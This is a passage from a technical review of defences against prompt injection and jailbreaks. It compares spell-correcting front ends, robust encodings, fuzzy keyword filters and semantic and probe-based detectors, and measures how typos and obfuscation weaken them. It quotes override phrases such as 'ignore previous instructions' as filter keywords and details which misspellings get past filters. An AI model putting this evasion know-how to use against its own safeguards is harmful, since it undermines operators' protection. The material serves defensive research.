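Film reviews contain many words outside such a small vocabulary, and for these the network often returns "unknown". The team compared three backoff strategies for this case:

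- Pass-through keeps the word as typed.
- Neutral backoff replaces it with "a", a word about equally common in positive and negative reviews.
- Background backoff runs a second network, trained on a larger collection of reviews with a vocabulary of 78,470 words.

The researchers then attacked a version of BERT, a language model Google introduced in 2018, that they had trained further to label reviews as positive or negative. Their program skipped short words and very common words, and went through the permitted changes to a single inner letter until BERT's answer became wrong. One edit per review cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. People could still understand the altered text. In a check of 50 reviews that BERT misclassified after the attack, 48 kept their original sentiment.

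The table gives BERT's accuracy with each defence. The word error rate is the share of words a corrector gets wrong when nearly every longer word in the text is misspelled.

| Defence | Word error rate | Accuracy, no attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial training | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline, an open-source spell checker | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
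| Semi-character network, pass-through | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Semi-character network, background | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Semi-character network, neutral | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

Adversarial training, a possible alternative to a corrector, trains the classifier further on misspelled reviews that it had got wrong. It barely helped here because the classifier did not learn to handle misspellings of words that were new to it. A separate corrector learns directly which word each misspelling stands for. This result comes from 2019 classifiers, and the exact figures do not carry over to present-day detectors.

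### Why the most accurate corrector was not the most robust

Background backoff made the fewest word errors, yet BERT was slightly more accurate under attack with neutral backoff. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure that they call sensitivity. Take a sentence $s$ and $n$ misspelled versions of it, $s'_1,\dots,s'_n$. Let $W$ be the corrector, let $V$ convert its output into the form that the classifier receives, and let $\#_u$ count the different results. Then

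$$S=\mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\#_u\big(V(W(s'_1)),\dots,V(W(s'_n))\big)}{n}\right]$$

Suppose a word has 100 possible misspellings, of which the main network corrects 80 and marks 20 as unknown. With pass-through, the classifier can receive the right word or any of 20 misspelled ones, so the sensitivity is 21%. With neutral backoff, it can receive only the right word or "a", so the sensitivity is 2%. If the background network corrects 10 of the 20 unknown words and turns the other 10 into 10 different wrong words, the sensitivity is 11%. Background backoff then makes half as many errors as neutral backoff, but an attacker who can try repeatedly has 10 different wrong words to test on the classifier instead of one, and needs only one of them to succeed.

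With all four kinds of edit mixed, the measured sensitivities for classifiers such as BERT were 30.3% with pass-through backoff, 14.7% with background and 11.3% with neutral. The effect is clearer with a simpler classifier that treats all unknown words alike. Under a one-edit attack, its accuracy was 58.6% with no corrector, 59.6% with the more accurate background backoff, and 63.2% with either pass-through or neutral backoff.

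Sensitivity does not settle every comparison. When the attacker could only swap letters, BERT's accuracy was 89.1% with background backoff and 88.3% with neutral.

### The cost on clean text

With neutral backoff, BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 90.3% to 88.3%. The drop was larger for paraphrase detection, in which the classifier decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. On 200 examples, accuracy without an attack fell from 89.0% to 84.0%. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this drop to the corrector changing correctly spelled names. For instance, if it replaces two different company names with "a", it can remove the only difference between two sentences.

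Pass-through caused no loss on the same clean examples. It also did better under a one-edit attack, with 84.5% accuracy versus 82.5% for neutral backoff, and was only slightly worse with two edits, at 81.5% versus 82.5%. So the choice of backoff depends on the task. An unfamiliar name in a film review is little help in telling whether the reviewer liked the film, but in a pair of sentences about business news it can determine the correct answer.

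These figures are losses of accuracy, not false-positive rates of a security filter. In a security filter, a two-point fall in accuracy could come from flagging more harmless texts, missing more harmful ones, or both. The experiments had no harmful class, so they cannot show which would happen.

A later test found a larger drop in accuracy. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of corrector with neutral backoff for six language tasks, and average accuracy on clean text fell from 86.2% to 78.2%. The worst result was on judging whether one sentence follows from another, where accuracy fell from 71.1% to 54.9%, not far above guessing.

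### Giving a word and its typos the same token

Jones and colleagues also tested the corrector against a stronger attacker, who could make one inner-letter edit in every word instead of in only one or two words per text. This rule allows more than 431 million versions of even the four words "the movie was miserable". The corrector's average accuracy dropped to 35.3%, although the attack searched only a tiny part of the possibilities. Defences of this kind weaken when an attacker makes kinds of edits that their designers did not assume.

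Robust encodings assign a word and its typos to the same token instead of guessing the intended word. A classifier trained on these tokens receives the same input for the word and its typos, so those typos cannot affect its output. However, different words can share a typo. "Aet", for example, could be "at" with an extra letter or "abet" with one missing. If "at" and "abet" have different tokens, "aet" can be assigned only one of them. If it is assigned the token for "at", an attacker can replace "abet" with "aet", and the classifier will receive the token for "at".

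The first version of the method puts all such words together. It takes the 100,000 most frequent words that meet its selection rules and links any two that share a typo. All the words in a linked group, including those connected only through other words, receive one token. This gives the greatest stability, which the researchers define as

$$\text{Stab}=-\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\lvert B(w_i)\rvert$$

where $\rho(w_i)$ is the frequency of a word and $B(w_i)$ is the set of tokens that its permitted typos can produce. The best possible value is −1, when every typo of every word leads to a single token.

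Putting words together also makes them indistinguishable to the classifier, and the second version of the method limits this loss. It represents each word by a list $v_i$ with a 1 in that word's own position and 0 everywhere else. The average of the lists in a group, weighted by frequency, is $\mu$. Fidelity is then

$$\text{Fid}=-\sum_i \rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

where $c(i)$ is the group that contains word $i$. For a group of two words with frequencies $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the loss works out as $2\rho_1\rho_2/(\rho_1+\rho_2)$. Merging a word that makes up 9% of a text with one that makes up 1% costs 0.018. Merging two words at 5% each costs 0.05. The measure therefore favours merging rare words into common ones.

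The program starts with every word in a group of its own. It then repeatedly merges the two groups that most increase

$$\Phi=\gamma\,\text{Fid}+(1-\gamma)\,\text{Stab}$$

and stops when no merger would increase it. A value of $\gamma=0$ gives the most stable grouping, and $\gamma=1$ keeps all words apart. The researchers used 0.3, which gave the best accuracy under attack on a separate set of film reviews.

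| System, average over six tasks | Clean text | Every word open to one edit |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | 6.6% |
| BERT with the semi-character corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% |
| BERT with the most stable encoding | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| BERT with the balanced encoding | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The figures for the two encodings' accuracy under attack are exact for the permitted edits, because most texts can produce only a few different encodings and a program can test them all. The figures for the first two systems come from a limited search, so their true accuracy under attack is probably lower.

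Robust encodings alter correctly spelled text on purpose, which is a clear disadvantage for a security filter. "Pervious" is one swap away from "previous", so if both are in the vocabulary, the most stable version must merge them. The shared token is the most frequent word in the group, so the classifier would receive "previous" whichever word the user typed. The balanced version also tends to lose the rarer word. This does little harm to a classifier of film reviews, but it might do more to a filter that searches for the wording of known attacks.

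The trade-off was much more favourable when the attacker could only rearrange the inner letters of words. Encodings built for this attack kept average accuracy at 81.4%, compared with 15.7% for BERT alone. Few words differ only in the order of their inner letters, so the encoding needs to merge far fewer of them.

### Filters for toxic comments and Facebook posts

A narrower kind of front end looks only for disguised versions of listed words. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, placed one before Perspective, a Google model that scores the toxicity of a comment from 0 to 1. They disguised 24 toxic comments with look-alike characters, repeated letters and inserted punctuation, generating 1,000 moderately altered and 1,000 heavily altered versions of each. Without the filter, the average score fell to about 0.5 or lower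 for 18 of the 24 comments at the moderate level and 22 at the heavy level. With the filter, the average came within 0.03 of the original score for 21 comments at the moderate level and 20 at the heavy level.

This was an easy test for the filter, because Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano had drawn its list of toxic terms from the same 24 comments. The obfuscation test also contained no harmless comments, so it could not measure how often the filter turns an innocent word into an insult. Most of these alterations are the kind that normalisation handles, and the researchers left swapped letters for later work.

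A second filter was built to reduce false positives. Perspective gave high scores to negated insults such as "they are NOT idiots", so the filter deleted the negated part before scoring. This lowered the example's score from 0.86 to 0.25 and left most of the 24 negated comments below 0.5, but it also discarded part of what users wrote.

Bhalerao and colleagues, most of whom worked at Facebook, tested a pipeline on posts that ask readers for likes or comments. One rule removes characters inserted between letters, and another replaces symbols, or combinations of symbols, that look like letters. The pipeline then uses embeddings designed to keep misspelled words close to the originals. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen post of the target kind scores higher than a randomly chosen other post. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

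| Classifier input | AUC, original posts | AUC, altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 0.612 |
| BERT with the two rules | 0.714 | 0.649 |
| FastText embeddings | 0.790 | 0.635 |
| FastText embeddings with the two rules | 0.792 | 0.751 |
| Spelling-aware embeddings with the two rules | 0.704 | 0.673 |

The FastText rows are for embeddings trained on 10,000 posts. FastText builds embeddings from short sequences of letters within each word, and with the two rules it did best on both original and altered posts. The new embeddings lost less accuracy than FastText when words were misspelled, but they were less accurate on the original posts. The two simple rules provided much of the protection and did not measurably reduce accuracy on original posts.

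AUC does not give a false-positive rate at any one threshold, and the paper reports no rate of false corrections. The test posts are also weak evidence of how the correction would perform on technical text. For example, one rule replaces "()" with "o" because they look alike, which would turn "print()" in a programmer's message into "printo".

### Fuzzy keyword matching

The fuzzy matcher in OWASP's guide for developers covers six words: "ignore", "bypass", "override", "reveal", "delete" and "system". An input word matches a listed word if it has the same first and last letters and the same inner letters in any order. This is close to the semi-character representation, but the matcher doesn't use the context that helps a neural corrector choose a word.

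A correctly spelled word passes all of these tests, so "system" matches "system", and in the sample code one match is enough to refuse the request. Working through the rule by hand shows that it would refuse "How does the immune system work?", "How long does recovery from bypass surgery take?" and a question about how to delete a row in a spreadsheet. "Previous" is not among the six words, so the filter allows it unless it occurs in the listed phrase "ignore previous instructions". The filter also allows "systems" because it is one letter too long to match "system".

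Rearranging the inner letters of the six words never produces another common English word, so nearly all the false positives come from correct spellings of those words. A developer could prevent these by requiring the input word to differ from the listed one. The filter would still refuse an ordinary request that contains a typo, such as "my sytsem is slow".

The guide's test function would not reveal any of this, because it runs the filter only on attacks and returns the share blocked. It measures the detection rate but not the false-positive rate, so a filter that refused everything would get a perfect score. One of the guide's own misspelled attacks also passes the filter, because the matcher does not cover that kind of misspelling.

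Commercial services have adopted similar checks. OpenRouter forwards users' requests to many different language models. Its *Prompt Injection Detection* describes patterns derived partly from the OWASP guide, though its list of words to check for scrambled letters has "prompt" in place of the guide's "delete". The documentation calls the screening a "filter, not a security boundary" and advises customers to limit what the model is allowed to do. Commercial detectors of other designs also produce false positives on single words. A release note by Lapine (2026) for a CrowdStrike detector announced fewer of them on harmless prompts with common words such as "ignore", but gave no rates.

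OpenIG, an open-source gateway that can sit between an application and a language model, offers two variants. One is a demonstration script from January 2026 in Open Identity Platform's *Prompt Injection Mitigation in AI Systems Using API Gateway*. It has seven keywords, including "system", "previous" and "instructions". The script uses the same letter test but replaces a matching word with the keyword instead of refusing the request. It then searches the corrected text for whole phrases, so "system" or "previous" alone does not trigger a block. The article shows the script blocking one misspelled attack and allowing two harmless requests. These three examples are too few to estimate error rates.

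OpenIG's built-in detector adds a second test. According to Open Identity Platform's *Class TypoglycemiaDetector*, a word that passes the letter test must also be within a set edit distance of the keyword, to avoid confusing real words that share the same letters. *Class LLMPromptGuardFilter* gives the default limit as three edits. This is too loose to separate "pervious" from "previous", which are one swap apart. The correctly spelled keyword has an edit distance of zero, so it also passes both tests unless the code makes an exception that the documentation does not mention.

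The documentation cannot be an exact description of the code. It gives "satin" and "saint" as an example of two words that share a fingerprint, but they would fail the first test because they end in different letters. Several of the misspelled keywords it lists as examples would also fail this test.

The table compares the three designs using results worked out by hand. The results for the built-in detector are based on the assumption that its keyword list contains "system" and "previous" and that its code follows the description.

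| Word in a harmless request | OWASP sample code | OpenIG demonstration script | OpenIG built-in detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| system | Flags | Allows | Flags |
| previous | Allows | Allows | Flags |
| pervious | Allows | Allows, but changes it to "previous" | Flags |
| sytsem | Flags | Allows, but changes it to "system" | Flags |
| systems | Allows | Allows | Allows |

The demonstration script would probably block the fewest harmless requests of the three, since it requires a whole phrase to match. But it passes its corrected text to the model, and the correction damages more than single words in that text.

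### Overcorrection of names, code and rare words

The OpenIG demonstration script splits text at every space and line break and joins the pieces with single spaces. Python uses line breaks and indentation to mark the structure of a program, so the model would receive Python code that no longer works. The script also strips punctuation from any word that matches a keyword, so `"system":` in a settings file would lose its quotation marks and colon.

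Spell-checking a language model's input has also made some models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Correcting a separate copy of the input for the filter avoids both problems, but the filter can still misjudge a name or rare word in that copy.

How often this can happen depends on how many inputs contain a word that the corrector does not recognise. In the film reviews that Pruthi and colleagues used, 5.25% of the words in the test set did not occur in the training set. If such words were spread independently, a text of 20 words would contain at least one with a probability of

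$$1-(1-0.0525)^{20}\approx 66\%$$

With neutral backoff, most of these texts would change even if every word in them were spelled correctly. A chatbot's users write about many more subjects than film reviewers do, so a corrector with a small vocabulary would probably change more of their messages.

Most changes made by a general spelling corrector need not cause a false positive. Replacing an unfamiliar surname with "a" removes information, but it rarely makes a sentence look more like an attack. A corrector that only restores attack keywords changes far fewer words, but each of its mistakes puts a suspicious word into a harmless text. A developer testing a general corrector should therefore measure how often it changes names, code and technical terms, and whether those changes alter the filter's decision. For a keyword corrector, the most useful test inputs are harmless texts that contain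 the keywords or words with nearly the same letters.

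## Experiments on semantic matching and on what misspellings do to it

Correcting an input's spelling before semantic matching helps only if misspellings make the matcher less accurate and the matcher works reasonably well on correctly spelled text. Researchers have measured both effects of misspellings and accuracy on correctly spelled text, mostly in separate experiments.

### Nearest attack, category centre or trained classifier

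The simplest semantic matcher scores an input by its similarity to the nearest stored attack, as the LMQL tutorial's five-sentence example does. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a much larger one to catch jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a model break its safety rules. Its reference set holds 13,811 English attacks from a public collection, each confirmed as unsafe by at least one of two existing detectors. A developer can add a new attack to such a matcher immediately, without any training.

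A matcher can instead compare the input with the centre of each attack category. If $S_c$ is the set of stored attacks in category $c$, the centre $\mu_c$ is the average of their embeddings, and the score is the similarity to the nearest centre:

$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{r\in S_c}e(r),\qquad s(x)=\max_c\,\cos\big(e(x),\mu_c\big)$$

*PhishSSL* (2025) applies this idea to fraudulent websites. It assigns each new site to the nearer of two centres, one for phishing sites and one for legitimate sites.

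Comparing an input with a few centres is faster than comparing it with thousands of attacks, but it works well only if the attacks in a category have similar embeddings. Suppose a category contains two attacks with the embeddings (4, 3) and (3, 4). The centre is (3.5, 3.5), and a copy of either attack has a similarity of 0.99 with it. If the embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the centre is (0.5, 0.5), and a copy of either attack scores only 0.71, while a harmless text with the embedding (1, 1) would score 1.

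Real attack categories seem to lie between these cases. *SoK* (2026), a study that maps types of prompt injection, grouped 4,663 attack records into 33 clusters by their embeddings and compared the clusters with attack-type labels. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match), agreement ranged from 0.41 to 0.61, depending on the embedding model and clustering method.

A trained classifier learns from the embeddings of legitimate texts as well as those of attacks. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, gives each number in the embedding a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

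$$p(x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(\mathbf{w}\cdot e(x)+b)\big)}$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is close to 1 for the attacks in the training data and close to 0 for the legitimate texts. The classifier can learn to ignore parts of the embedding that reflect a topic common to both groups, which a plain similarity score cannot do. However, it may learn accidental differences between the two groups. The developer also has to retrain it to cover a new kind of attack.

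### What a change of threshold costs

Alanova and colleagues tested their matcher on four public collections of harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows the English results, with thresholds chosen separately for each collection.

| Test collection | Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections from the same source as the reference set | 0.790 | 27.2% | 1.3% |
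| | 0.725 | 78.0% | 28.4% |
| Prompt injections from another source | 0.600 | 98.7% | 0.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.790 | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| | 0.714 | 41.0% | 17.0% |
| Aegis, a collection of varied unsafe content | 0.780 | 5.1% | about 1% |
| | 0.619 | 49.9% | 29.3% |

On the first collection, lowering the threshold from 0.790 to 0.725 nearly triples the detection rate but multiplies the false-positive rate by more than twenty. The stored attacks came from the training part of that collection, so even a reference set that closely resembles the test attacks does not guarantee good results.

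A threshold that works well for one kind of text can also be useless for another. A threshold of 0.600 works almost perfectly on the second collection, but on the first it would flag at least 28.4% of harmless prompts, because 0.725 already flags that many and a lower threshold cannot flag fewer. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which links similar queries to find related attacks, uses 0.8 because higher thresholds missed related queries and lower ones added noise.

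Detection rates on JailbreakBench and Aegis may be low partly because of how injection is defined. Someone who asks directly for harmful content is not trying to override the developer's instructions, and the request may not resemble a stored injection. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026), which tests injection detectors, stopped counting a set of JailbreakBench prompts for this reason.

On the second collection, the semantic matcher also caught between 78.5% and 87.7% of the attacks after translation into Russian, Chinese or Arabic, at a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Every stored attack was in English, so a phrase list could not have caught the translations.

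A larger reference set has much the same effect as a lower threshold. A new example can raise an input's highest similarity but never reduce it, so at a fixed threshold each addition can only add flags. In one test on English prompts, a quarter of Alanova and colleagues' reference set caught 94.8% of attacks with 63.2% false positives, and the full set caught 98.1% with 80.1%. Jaiswal and colleagues advise developers to keep adding newly discovered attacks to the store and to tune the threshold to an acceptable false-positive rate. Developers who do this have to retune the threshold as the store grows.

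Filters without a similarity score also trade missed attacks against false positives. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used a language model to judge prompts and tested four versions of its instructions on indirect injections, which are attacks that arrive in retrieved content. One version caught 11% of them with 1.4% false positives, and another caught 93% with 18.9% false positives.

AUC combines a detector's results at all thresholds, including many that no developer would use, and a detector that ranks prompts well may still block too many legitimate ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) therefore evaluates detectors at low false-positive rates as well as by how well they rank prompts.

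### Classifiers trained on embeddings

*Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (Ayub and Majumdar, 2024) compared three embedding models and three kinds of classifier on 467,057 prompts, of which 109,934 were malicious. The best combination was OpenAI embeddings with a random forest, which averages the decisions of many decision trees. It had an AUC of 0.764, a precision of 0.867 and a recall of 0.87. Logistic regression on the same embeddings had an AUC of 0.637. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed no clear boundary between malicious and benign prompts, which may explain why the random forest, a more flexible classifier, did better.

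The 357,123 benign prompts came from the same six public collections as the attacks. One of these, a "cleaned" prompt-injection dataset, supplied about 97% of all prompts before deduplication. The paper does not explain how that dataset separates benign prompts from malicious ones, so its benign prompts may differ greatly from what ordinary chatbot users write.

The paper reports no false-positive rate, and its precision, recall and AUC are inconsistent if the first two refer to attacks. Since 23.5% of the prompts were attacks, that precision and recall would imply a false-positive rate of about 4.1%. A detector that catches 87% of attacks at that rate must have an AUC of at least 0.87 × 0.959 ≈ 0.83, which is more than the reported 0.764. The figures are consistent if precision and recall are weighted averages over both classes and the AUC comes from yes-or-no decisions instead of scores.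 The classifier would then have caught about 56% of attacks with a false-positive rate of about 4%. The paper doesn't confirm this reading, but the 87% is unlikely to be the share of attacks that the classifier caught.

Later results look much better, but they come from an easier test. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) trained seven kinds of classifier on embeddings of 384 numbers. The best had an AUC of 0.990, and logistic regression caught 94.7% of harmful prompts with 5.4% false positives. All the benign prompts came from AlpacaEval, a collection of general requests, and all the harmful training prompts came from a different source, so a classifier could do well by recognising the style of each collection.

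Ahmed and colleagues also lowered the threshold for their best classifier from 0.25 to 0.03 to catch a kind of attack it had missed completely. They report that it then detected 100% of those attacks, with no false positives among 2,000 benign prompts. This result is doubtful, because lowering a threshold cannot remove false positives, and their reported precision of 95.2% at 0.25 implies that the classifier was already flagging roughly 5% of benign prompts.

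### Early tools that store known attacks

In the master's thesis *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions* (Tallinn University of Technology), Gakh (2024) tested three open-source tools on 5,081 attacks and only 50 benign prompts. The attacks all tried to make an application reveal its hidden instructions. Gakh generated them from templates and kept only those that worked. The overall detection rates below are calculated from the thesis's results for each kind of attack.

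| Tool | Main methods | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | Trained text classifier | 69.8% | 2% |
| Vigil | Stored attacks, trained text classifier, phrase rules | 82.0% | 0% |
| Rebuff | Stored attacks, language-model judge, phrase rules | 98.6% | 44% |

All of Rebuff's false positives came from its language-model judge, which flagged 22 of the 50 benign prompts. The other checks, including the comparison with stored attacks, flagged none. Rebuff's precision was still 99.6% because the test had a hundred times as many attacks as benign prompts.

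In Gakh's tests, the results from matching against stored attacks alone were sensitive to the threshold. Vigil flags an input if its cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) from a stored attack is small enough. At a limit of 0.2, Vigil's store caught 96.8% of attacks and flagged 7 of the 50 benign prompts (14%). At 0.17, it caught 81.5% and flagged no benign prompts. Rebuff's store caught no attacks at its default similarity threshold of 0.9 and 83.1% at 0.831, with no false positives at either setting.

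Gakh chose the limit of 0.17 after measuring the test prompts. Among attacks that used a standard "ignore" phrase, the largest distance was 0.1695, and the smallest among benign prompts was 0.1742. The absence of false positives therefore follows from the choice of threshold and is weak evidence of how the filter would perform for new users. Even without such tuning, a filter with an actual false-positive rate of almost 6% would flag none of 50 benign prompts about one time in twenty. For real use, Gakh instead recommends storing three quarters of the known attacks and tuning the threshold on the remaining quarter and a large number of benign prompts.

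Obfuscation lowered detection. With the limit at 0.17, Vigil's store caught every plain attack that contained the "ignore" phrase, but only 80.7% of those with digits in place of some letters and 64.2% of those that also had long runs of repeated characters. Normalisation can undo both changes, so these losses don't show that a spelling corrector is needed.

A newer trained classifier did much better when Gakh installed it in Vigil. It caught at least 98.3% of each kind of attack, including the obfuscated ones, but flagged 4 of the 50 benign prompts. Ayub and Majumdar tested the same classifier on their own collection and found an AUC of 0.511, barely better than chance, so the choice of test prompts can evidently affect results more than the choice of detector.

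### Closeness of topic and sameness of intent

A filter is meant to detect attempts to attack the model, but a semantic matcher only measures whether two texts have similar content. A question about an attack has the same subject as the attack and often uses the same words, so their embeddings are likely to be close.

Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) applies this distinction to posts that quote hate speech or misinformation to reject it. Classifiers often mislabel these posts as hate speech or misinformation. Quotation marks would help a classifier recognise a mention, but people often leave them out in informal writing.

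Negation causes a similar problem. Some embedding models, including the one that Ahmed and colleagues describe, represent a text by averaging the lists of numbers for its individual pieces. Adding "never" to a ten-word instruction reverses its meaning but contributes only one of the eleven words in the average. The model also adjusts the other words' lists to their context, but the change may not be large enough to cross a threshold. In toxicity detection, for example, Perspective gave high scores to negated insults, a problem that Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano tried to correct.

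*The Mirror Design Pattern* measured false positives on 2,386 harmless documents about security that quote or discuss attacks. A simple classifier based on text patterns flagged 51.9% of them, and 12.3% at a higher threshold. Prompt Guard 2, a small neural detector from Meta that takes more account of meaning, flagged 21.3%. Neither stores embeddings of known attacks, but the second result shows that a detector that takes account of meaning can still mistake a quoted attack for a real one.

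Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found even higher rates with probes. A probe is a small classifier whose input is a language model's internal states, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Probes are similar to embedding matching because both use numbers that a neural network computes from a text, but a probe uses the states of a model built to generate text, whereas a semantic matcher uses an embedding built for comparison.

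Standard probes flagged 92% to 98% of harmless texts that had the same format as an injection. Kale and Vishwanath then added such texts to the training data, along with copies of attacked conversations with the injection removed. This cut false positives on the harmless texts to 3–16%, and on conversations without an injection from 41–80% to 4–27%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the retrained probes caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 91%.

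The same training data improved a text-only filter as well as the probes. A matcher that stores examples could include harmless questions and quotations about attacks for the same purpose, as CASCADE does with its benign reference texts. In applications outside the training data, the probes' false-positive rates stayed low, but detection varied with the model and the method of setting the threshold.

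*PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) compares tasks instead of texts, using a language model to work out which task the developer intended and whether the input adds an unrelated one. The paper reports substantially fewer missed attacks than existing defences, but modestly more false alarms than the best of them.

### How a typo changes tokens and embeddings

Before a neural network processes a text, a program splits it into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. A typo can change the split. *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2022) gives the example of "robustness", which is split into "robust" and "ness". An extra "d" at the end leaves both tokens intact, so the network can probably still recover the meaning. A typo in the middle of a word can leave none of the original tokens, so the network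 must build an embedding from fragments that have little to do with the intended word.

Models that build word embeddings from short letter sequences have a similar weakness. "Ignore" contains the three-letter sequences "ign", "gno", "nor" and "ore", and "ignroe" keeps only the first. "Instructons" keeps seven of the ten sequences in "instructions". A single typo therefore removes a larger share of the sequences in a short word, and many of the words in typical attack phrases are short.

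Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas measured how misspellings affect a search system that uses embeddings to match questions with passages of text. They misspelled each word with 20% probability, or a little over one typo in an average six-word question. A question scores 1 point if the first relevant passage comes top, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to 1/10, and 0 if it is lower. The table shows the average score, called MRR@10, as a percentage for an ordinary system and for one trained on misspelled questions.

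| Questions | Ordinary training | Training on typos |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling | 28.1 | 29.1 |
| Typos in random words | 15.1 | 22.8 |
| Typos only outside very common words | 11.8 | 19.5 |
| Typos only in phrases shared with the right passage | 10.5 | 17.6 |

The last row is the closest to an attack on a semantic matcher, because an attacker would misspell the words that the input shares with a stored attack. Training on typos helped in every row without reducing performance on correctly spelled questions. In this training, the system learned both to find the right passage from a misspelled question and to place each question close to its misspelled versions and far from other questions. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that separating misspelled queries from their neighbours works better than only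 moving them towards the correct spelling. A filter needs this separation too, because otherwise a misspelled harmless question could end up near an attack.

Edizel, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Misspelling Oblivious Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings of single words with two aims. One part of the training, $L_{FT}$, is the usual method of FastText, in which a word's embedding has to predict the words around it. The other, $L_{SC}$, moves a misspelling towards the correct word. Training minimises

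$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{FT}+\alpha\,\frac{|T|}{|M|}\,L_{SC}$$

where $|T|$ is the number of words in the ordinary text and $|M|$ is the number of misspelling pairs, about 20 million. The fraction prevents the larger dataset from dominating, and $\alpha$ sets the importance of spelling. The new embeddings matched people's judgements of similarity better than FastText when words were badly misspelled. For a standard set of word pairs, they did worse when most of the words were spelled correctly, so in this case robustness had a cost on clean text.

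In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) tested how typos affect a small language model's internal states, using 110 pairs of prompts that differed by a one-character typo. The average cosine similarity between the two final states was 0.857, and the model predicted the same next token for only 47.3% of the pairs. When Shravan built the input from the individual bytes of each token, these figures rose to 0.879 and 55.5%. However, this method also gives unrelated words with similar spelling, such as "compute" and "commute", similar input representations.

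### Typing errors and probes: *Latent Undertow*

None of these studies gives a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) gives one for a probe that reads the internal state of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B at the end of the user's message.

The first experiment measured how far a typo turns a model's internal state from its original direction. In three language models, replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard turned the state at the misspelled token by 43° to 56° on average (a cosine of 0.73 to 0.56). Ten tokens later, the effect was below 15% of its original size. None of these typos changed the number of tokens, so a typo can have a large local effect even when it doesn't split a word into more tokens.

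David and colleagues then trained the probe on correctly typed messages from 29 public datasets, with 168,440 texts in all, about a third of them malicious. The test messages contained up to five kinds of error:

- a full stop in place of a final question mark
- a wrong letter in the last word
- a wrong letter in an earlier word
- a capital letter just before a punctuation mark
- a missing or extra full stop at the end

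This changed an average of 3.3 characters per message. Detection fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at a 1% false-positive rate, and from 99.5% to 96.7% at a 5% rate. The AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, which shows that it is a poor guide to performance at a low false-positive rate.

Recalibrating the threshold did not recover the loss, since the 85.4% is already for a threshold that gives 1% false positives on the misspelled messages. The misspellings lowered the scores of some attacks and raised those of some harmless messages, so the two groups overlapped more. Even at 5% false positives, the probe detected a slightly smaller share of attacks in misspelled text than it had at 1% in clean text.

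A more complex classifier at the same position lost 12.5 percentage points, so the problem was where the probe read rather than its simplicity. The next table shows the loss, in percentage points of detection at a 1% false-positive rate, for probes that read more of the message. The last column is for a much harsher test with a typo in every second word.

| Part of the message that the probe reads | About three errors, mostly near the end | Typos in every second word |
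|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, simple average | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, highest values only | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Reading more tokens almost removes the effect of a few errors near the end. When errors occur throughout the text, a simple average includes all the damage, while using learned weights or taking the highest values can partly avoid it.

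The team also tried two ways to reduce the effect of misspellings on the probe that reads a single token. Retraining it on messages with random combinations of errors raised detection on misspelled messages to 93.8%, 3.7 points below its result on clean ones. The second method adds about 30 neutral tokens after the message and reads the model's state at the end of them, where the typos have less effect. The model then returns to its earlier state, so the extra tokens don't affect its answer. This method detected 99.3% on clean messages and 98.7% on misspelled ones, a difference of 0.6 points.

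These figures come from test messages drawn from the same datasets as the training messages. When David and colleagues tested the probe on datasets they had left out of training, detection at a 1% false-positive rate averaged 38.9% on clean text and 35.4% on text with typos. The added tokens raised the result on clean text to 47.2%. Unfamiliar kinds of text were a much bigger problem than typos. At a fixed threshold, the probe also flagged over 99% of the harmless messages in one unfamiliar dataset of conversations with software tools.

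### Training on misspelled text or correcting it first

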